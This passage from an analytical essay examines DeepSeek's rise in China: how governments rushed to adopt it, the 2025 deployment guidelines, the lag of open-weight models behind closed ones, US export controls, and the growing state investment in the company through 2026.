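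There was some dissent in the official press. *DeepSeek接入政务系统,公务员要下岗了?* ("DeepSeek joins government systems: will civil servants lose their jobs?"), a 2025 commentary by the Shanghai outlet 上观新闻, welcomed the new tools but quoted a local legislator who thought people flooded the 12345 hotline with calls because it still had real people on it. The commentary also described a couple's visit to a government counter, where staff refused the digital marriage certificate shown in an official app because their machine could read only the original. A better language model would not have helped, since the departments' systems did not accept each other's records.

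### Computing power, errors and leaks

Thome identifies a lack of computing power and energy as the main obstacle to wider use. China had announced more than 500 new data centres in the two years after it launched East Data West Computing. Companies had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, but many stood unused. Some of the builders, including an MSG manufacturer, had little to do with computing. A city could therefore struggle to find usable capacity even though the country had idle data centres.

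Many people saw "server busy" messages on DeepSeek's own app in early 2025. Private deployments did not depend on DeepSeek's servers. Thome found no widespread reports of failures in government services by late March, though most of these were only weeks old.

Thome also reports warnings about accuracy, data security and cost, and attributes them to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The warnings closely match the article by 李, 阮 and 吴, who sign as members of the People Zhongke Research Institute. Their article ends by promoting a customer-service system from their own organisation and People's Daily Online, so the three had something to gain from arguing that simply installing DeepSeek was dangerous.

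Their objections are still reasonable. A model can give a plausible but false answer about a benefit or a permit, and the public will blame the government. Private deployment keeps data away from outside companies, but a badly protected local system can still leak it. The authors wanted to forbid offices from sending non-public data to a model over an outside connection. They also described an approval process in which AI shortened some steps but total costs rose because the office had to hire people to check the results.

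### Who drove the rush

The central government had been encouraging this kind of project since March 2024, when "AI+", its initiative to spread AI through industry and public services, first appeared in the Government Work Report. The 2025 report added support for the "extensive application" of large models. But Shenzhen and the six energy groups had already installed DeepSeek when Premier Li Qiang delivered the report on 5 March, so it can only have endorsed a rush that was under way. Thome interprets the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings at which Li spoke, as a signal to deploy DeepSeek across the country, but the passages she quotes from the report don't mention any company. At the end of March, the central government had still not announced that it would adopt DeepSeek itself.

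State firms were under more direct pressure. In the second half of February, the commission that supervises central state-owned enterprises told them to make AI a priority in their plans for 2026 to 2030 and to spend more on it. But orders alone had not worked before. Trivium China points out that Xi had pushed these companies to adopt digital technology for over a decade, and in a 2022 survey only 4.5% of their executives said the effort was meeting expectations. In early 2025, however, a cheap and capable Chinese model became available.

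Competition among officials best explains why so many governments adopted DeepSeek in the same few weeks. In Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, city leaders attended a lecture on 15 February about adopting an "AI mindset". Six days later, the city's high-tech zone had its own full version of R1, according to Zhengzhou Evening News (2025), which called the zone the first district in Zhengzhou to install one for government work. The city's party chief, An Wei, had told senior officials to "deeply study and master" models such as DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025). A county party secretary in Guangxi ordered staff to download DeepSeek, and a district official in Shaanxi called AI adoption mandatory.

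Many places claimed to have been first. Shenzhen Government Online called the city the first in the country to announce a DeepSeek deployment, while EyeShenzhen called it the first in Guangdong to provide the model to all its agencies. Jiang, Li and Yuan (2025), in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech*, credited Guangzhou with pioneering the model's use. 李 and colleagues described the mood in some places as "if you launch it, I'll launch it too", and complained of exaggerated publicity.

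DeepSeek appealed partly because it was useful, since language models are well suited to hotlines and document searches. But Zhengzhou's high-tech zone could hardly have established within six days that DeepSeek was worth the cost. More likely, the open release made adoption cheap, the AI+ initiative made it politically safe, and each city then had a reason not to be last. This is fairly good evidence for the systemic account of how a model spreads in China, but it is not evidence about how DeepSeek came to build one.

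### The guidelines of October 2025

On 10 October 2025 the central government's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its planning agency published rules for these projects. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage thirteen uses, including answering the public's questions, drafting documents, helping law enforcement and predicting disasters.

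The two agencies objected to how some governments had done this. They told departments to avoid "blind pursuit of technological leadership", duplicate systems and forced use, and called these "digital formalism", meaning technology for show. Yuan Yue, the chairman of a data company, had made a similar complaint that spring in a bulletin from Peking University (2025). Yuan warned against building systems and neglecting their use, citing the inefficient "city brain" projects, an earlier generation of software for managing cities.

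The agencies' remedy was to centralise. A province may run the computing equipment and models and offer them to the governments below it, while cities follow the province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use a higher government's system rather than build their own. Longgang, one of the first districts to install DeepSeek, is at the county level, so under these rules it would normally have used Shenzhen's or Guangdong's system. The rules could reduce the number of governments with their own copy of a model even as more officials use one.

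The guidelines also limit models to a "supportive" role. Public services must display a warning about the model's limitations, and departments must check its answers, for example by having staff review them or by comparing several models. Nobody may enter state secrets into an unclassified system. Departments should choose market-tested products that suppliers have registered with the regulator for common tasks. Nine months after R1's release, the central government had endorsed language models for official work, but the guidelines did not recommend DeepSeek or any other model or provider.

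### DeepSeek's share after the first rush

Nobody appears to have published a count of the models that Chinese governments use in 2026. The nearest figures are for companies, and governments may choose differently. According to Aigazine, a secondary source, DeepSeek's share of companies' model use rose from 10.3% in the first half of 2025 to 18.4% in the second, which put it third behind Qwen at 32.1% and ByteDance's Doubao at 21.3%. The Wire China reports that use of Qwen and DeepSeek is hard to measure because anyone can download and adapt them. This is a particular problem for state bodies, which often run models on closed networks.

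The evidence from governments is scattered. Officials in Xiamen listed more than 100 possible uses of AI so that companies could offer to supply them. Most called for a large model, but only a few recommended DeepSeek by name, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that published a translation. Slides from June 2026 on the website of the Fujian Department of Industry and Information Technology show Qwen drafting official documents, with DeepSeek as one of several alternatives. The slides look like a supplier's sales presentation, so they are weak evidence of what Fujian's offices use. Still, both documents suggest that DeepSeek had become one option among several, as it had been at the Gui'an developer from the start.

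## Does the evidence support the official explanation?

By late 2026 there was much more evidence about DeepSeek than when officials first explained its success. They had made three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that China's system produced the company, that it was one of many, and that American export controls had failed.

### Was DeepSeek a breakthrough at all?

Chinese scholars disagreed about how significant DeepSeek's achievement was. The Sunday Guardian's *What Chinese media and experts are saying on AI disruptor DeepSeek* reports that the economist Xu Chenggang denied that DeepSeek was a breakthrough because, unlike OpenAI, it had not introduced "new scaling laws". A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more computing power.

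Jia Kai and three other fellows of a policy research centre in Guangdong disagreed with Xu. They argued that high investment no longer guaranteed high performance and that more and more people in the industry were questioning the scaling law.

Both sides were partly right. DeepSeek reached a given level of performance with less computing power, which means a smaller a in the formula. That was a real achievement, but it gives no reason to doubt the law, because a company with efficient methods and more chips will do better still. DeepSeek has since acted as though scale matters. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1, and the company raised more than 150 billion yuan in 2026.

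Xu's lower estimate of DeepSeek fits the systemic account. A country with many good engineers is likely to produce excellent engineering eventually, whereas a new scientific principle would depend more on a few unusual people.

### Did China's system produce DeepSeek?

The best argument for the official explanation starts with DeepSeek's staff. Many Chinese technology firms look for people trained abroad, but Liang has said that his core team studied entirely in China, according to The Star's *Brainpower or state control?* (2025). The universities that taught them are mostly public, so DeepSeek could depend heavily on the state without ever receiving a grant.

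The state had also spent years building up the industry around them. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the national AI plan of 2017 redirected an existing network of government venture funds towards AI. Officials created an average of 238 such funds a year between 2013 and 2018. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, though much of that was private money. Local governments offered subsidies and research parks, and censorship kept most large Western competitors out of the market.

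Regulatory restraint may also have helped DeepSeek, which started in 2023. In April that year, the internet regulator proposed that generative AI companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and of everything their models produced, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were much softer.

But officials designed most of this support for other kinds of AI. In 2017, according to Carnegie, policymakers were thinking of facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, China was behind despite years of heavy investment. Its universities, subsidies and protected market already existed, so they cannot by themselves explain why a Chinese company caught up two years later. They also cannot explain why that company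 was DeepSeek, since Baidu and Alibaba had the same advantages and far more money.

The exceptional account does better on both points. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, which had no outside investors until 2026, so nobody was pressing it to build a profitable app. High-Flyer also had chips, as Liang had reportedly stockpiled more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors before the United States banned their export to China. The AI consultant Dylan Patel estimated that the number was closer to 50,000. Few start-ups founded in 2023 could have had anything like that many. Even the team partly supports this account, because most companies could have hired the same graduates, but Liang was unusual in relying on them.

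Carnegie writes that China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. It infers this from how they behaved afterwards, showing new confidence and meeting AI founders, and cites nobody who was present when they heard the news. The premier's invitation to Liang shows that some officials had noticed him before R1 became famous, though they may not have expected him to match OpenAI. If the leaders were surprised, they probably had not planned DeepSeek's success. They could still have created the conditions for it, just as a government can fund good universities without knowing which graduates will do something remarkable.

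Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, made a much stronger claim of state involvement. In *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, Yam and Ha (2025) suggested that DeepSeek's links with the government could explain its rapid rise. Their main evidence was Liang's meeting with Premier Li Qiang and Zhejiang province's listing of High-Flyer as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023, which brings lower taxes and access to research subsidies.

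Neither High-Flyer's high-tech enterprise status nor the meeting shows that DeepSeek had support "at the highest level". Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold that status, and Yam and Ha name no subsidy that High-Flyer or DeepSeek received. The meeting took place on the day DeepSeek released R1, so it could not have helped DeepSeek build the model. Yam and Ha also quote Liang saying that he had no plans to raise money and that his problem was a shortage of chips, which would be odd if the state had been funding the company. At most, the tax status probably saved High-Flyer some money.

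The systemic account therefore reasonably describes what DeepSeek could draw on, mainly people, but it does not explain well why this company succeeded when it did. Officials have not identified any policy, grant or data centre without which R1 would have failed.

### Is DeepSeek one of many?

Later events have supported this claim more than the others. When the legislature's spokesman described DeepSeek in March 2025 as part of a rising group, few foreigners could have named another member. By December 2026, DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best in the world, ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one.

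*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
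| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because a month had passed since its release, and Ergo's was 177 days. R1's lag at release was a surprising 130 days, measured from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI published an early version of o1. Meta had come closer to the leading closed models the year before without causing nearly as much shock, so R1's fame owed a lot to its price and Chinese origin.

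In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 on most public tests, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. The claim about R1 is an exaggeration, but the newer models were clearly more useful. In June 2026 the stock market valued Zhipu at $95 billion, well above DeepSeek's valuation.

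China has a broad base of capable AI companies, but this doesn't show that the state created it. Private investors, a huge home market, intense competition and a large supply of engineers could produce the same result, and the state is responsible for only some of those. A better test, which officials have not offered, would be to compare companies that received a lot of state support with similar ones that received little, and see which built better models.

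State investment in Chinese AI did become more common. Fortune's *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026) cites figures from the data company PitchBook, which counted fewer than ten AI deals a year involving government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Some of that money may have helped DeepSeek's rivals. But investors like to back companies that are already doing well, so the growth in deals could be as much a result of the industry's success as a cause of it.

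The later successes may also be partly due to DeepSeek itself, which published its models and detailed accounts of its methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the architecture of V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. One part, called multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier text to save memory. Another divides the model into many small "experts" and uses only a few for each word. The report also explains how DeepSeek spread the work evenly among the experts, a common difficulty with this design.

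In 2025 DeepSeek published another method, sparse attention. A standard model compares each new word with all the earlier ones, which takes a great deal of computation in a long document. DeepSeek added a small, fast component called an indexer, which picks out the earlier words most likely to matter, and the model compares the new word only with those. Other researchers soon worked on the idea. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), by the team behind Meituan's LongCat models, cites DeepSeek's reports on it. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), a paper about DeepSeek's method, cites Zhipu's GLM-5.2, in which every four layers share one indexer.

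Citations cannot show how much these companies gained from DeepSeek, and the companies also had their own ideas. The LongCat paper also cites mixture of block attention, a rival method from Moonshot. DeepSeek borrowed as well, since V3 is a version of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Still, if several Chinese laboratories did well partly by following DeepSeek, their successes are not independent evidence for the system, because some of the credit belongs to one unusual company and its decision to publish.

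Supporters of the systemic account can reasonably reply that anyone could read DeepSeek's papers, but Chinese companies made the most of them, and that using such methods takes skilled engineers, money and many chips. But the comparison with America is not quite fair, because the strongest American laboratories keep their best models closed. Amazon's lag shows only that fewer strong American companies are competing to release open models.

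Some evidence also predates R1. Alibaba had been publishing open-weight models since 2023, and Carnegie notes that by the end of 2024 both Alibaba and Tencent were developing increasingly sophisticated ones. This work cannot have been a response to R1, so it is better evidence of a broad base than anything that came later.

### Did export controls fail?

State media used R1 to argue that American chip restrictions could not hold China back. R1's release 27 months after the first controls is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the early controls had large gaps. Nvidia designed new chips for China that stayed just within the rules, and Chinese companies had stockpiled older ones. Carnegie concludes that the controls had a modest effect for these reasons.

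Xinhua itself reported that DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a weakened version of a better chip. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023. R1, which was built on V3, therefore shows that a clever team could do a great deal with American chips it had mostly been free to buy, but we can't tell from it what the team could have done without them.

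V4 was a better test because it came out after the controls had been tightened for another two and a half years. Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the model for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it proved that the controls were working. DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, and the company had too few chips to serve it widely. McGuire believes the controls helped the United States gain a lead of about seven months, and that closing the loopholes would extend that lead to years.

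Some of McGuire's evidence weakens the case for chip controls. He repeats American officials' claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are banned in China. V4's technical report does not name the chips used, although V3's did. If the officials are right, the controls failed to keep DeepSeek from getting the most important hardware. McGuire also cites accusations that DeepSeek distilled American models by collecting their answers. His colleague Michael Horowitz mentions allegations of more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Distillation would help explain how DeepSeek stayed close with fewer chips, but it would also mean that chip controls alone cannot secure a lead.

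It is also hard to say how much of the seven-month gap the controls explain. American companies were already ahead when the controls began, a month before ChatGPT came out. McGuire suggested in April 2026 that the gap might be widening, but Raschka's figures for Moonshot's models later that year show no widening. Raschka's method covers only publicly available models, and American laboratories may have had better ones in private.

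DeepSeek's behaviour is more informative than either government's claims. The company has kept acting as if Liang was right to call chips its main problem. When it released the final version of V4 in August 2026, it raised prices overall and charged more at busy times. 张经纬 (2026), in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* ("Liang Wenfeng comes down the mountain: what is DeepSeek looking for?"), explains that the new prices could push less urgent work into quiet hours, so the same computing power would serve more customers. DeepSeek then doubled the target for its second funding round, partly because high-end Nvidia chips kept rising in price.

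Officials were right that the controls did not stop China from building excellent models, but the controls did make the work slower and more expensive. Online commenters quoted in state media called them "counterproductive", which depends on whether they end up giving China a chip industry that can replace Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips from the start, with a release expected in 2027. Nobody can say that the controls have backfired until that model is out.

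### How the state's role changed in 2026

The state's direct involvement in DeepSeek grew only after R1, starting with supervision. According to Carnegie, Zhejiang authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets.

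In May 2026 Fortune wrote, incorrectly, that DeepSeek's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government, with the country's older chip fund as lead investor. When the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of some 50 billion, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The biggest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had invested indirectly, later disclosed in a regulatory filing that DeepSeek was valued at more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

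The investment terms were unusual. Outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, received no votes, and could not sell for five years. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports one exception, the national AI fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights.

That privilege shows that the state wanted a formal place in the company, and that Liang could not or would not refuse. The fund invested about 980 million yuan, which would buy roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek at the disclosed valuation, so it cannot outvote Liang unless it has unpublished special rights, such as the golden share that ChinaTalk had warned about. Its seat may be more useful for getting information, and officials have other ways to influence a company.

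Liang seems to have used his strong position to protect the way he worked. According to one of Jiang's sources, he told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. A transcript of a May meeting with investors leaked in July and spread widely online, though DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine. Feng's *Low profile, high AI ambition* (2026) identifies the main theme of Liang's remarks as "restraint", by which he meant open models and low profit margins. The remarks sound much like his interviews from before R1, which suggests that official favour had not changed his aims.

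The leak disrupted the second round. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported the suspension in late July. DeepSeek resumed the round in August and had raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors by the end of October. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by the Chinese outlet 智东西, state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed financial firms each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan, and the national AI fund invested another 1 billion.

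A 27% share comes to roughly 28 billion yuan, but it did not bring matching control. 郭文青 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* ("DeepSeek's second round lands: who are the 31 investors?") that, according to registration records from November, the new investors hold their stakes through another partnership and have no votes. The partnership owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile is among its largest members, but Tencent and CATL each put in more.

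This money could not have helped DeepSeek build R1, which it released 17 months before the first round closed. But if V5 succeeds, officials will have a much better case for sharing the credit than they had in 2025, because DeepSeek will have built it with money from state investors and chips from Huawei.
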